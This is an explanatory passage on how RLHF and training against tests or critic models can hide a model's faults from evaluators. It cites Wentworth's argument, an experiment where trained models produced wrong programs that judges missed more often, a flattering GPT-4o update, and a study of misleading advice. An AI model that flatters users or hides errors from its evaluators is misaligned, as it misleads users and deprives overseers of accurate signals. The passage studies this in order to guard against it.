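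Engineers usually make technology safe by trying a design, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it. RLHF rewards whatever looks good to people, so it removes the signs of failure along with some of the failures. Wentworth calls RLHF "uniquely terrible" among alignment methods for this reason. He adds that the model need not be clever or deceptive, because training selects for faults that people systematically overlook even when the model is weak.

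Suppose a model has 100 faults and raters notice 80 of them. Training fixes 60 of those 80 and makes the other 20 too subtle for raters to notice. The model now has fewer faults, but all 40 that remain are hidden, up from 20 before training. Whether training helped overall depends on what would have happened to the 80 visible faults without it. If developers would have found and fixed them all before release, the model would have been released with 20 faults rather than 40.

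Wen and colleagues' programming experiment fits this account, because training made wrong programs less readable and judges missed more of the errors. The GPT-4o update fits less well, because its flattery passed OpenAI's tests but users noticed it within days. The customers in Liang and colleagues' study also recognised bad advice once they learned what they had bought. Training on one kind of rating hides faults from that rating, but other kinds of evidence can still reveal them.

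Wentworth would answer that such evidence may come too late. His example is leaded petrol, which made engines run more smoothly but harmed people over decades, too slowly for a short laboratory test to reveal the damage. He also considers the objection that humanity has survived even though organisations have always rewarded people for hiding problems. He replies that wiping out the species was hard with twentieth-century technology, so past survival is little comfort.

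Other kinds of training share this problem with RLHF. Training against automated tests favours faults that the tests miss, and training against CriticGPT would favour faults that CriticGPT misses. Wentworth extends the warning to any organisation that trains away each problem it notices until it no longer notices any.

Developers can reduce this danger by keeping some checks out of training and using them only to decide whether to release a model. This still selects for models that pass the checks, but much more weakly than training on them would. Picking the best of ten finished versions gives a KL divergence of only 1.4 by the best-of-n formula.
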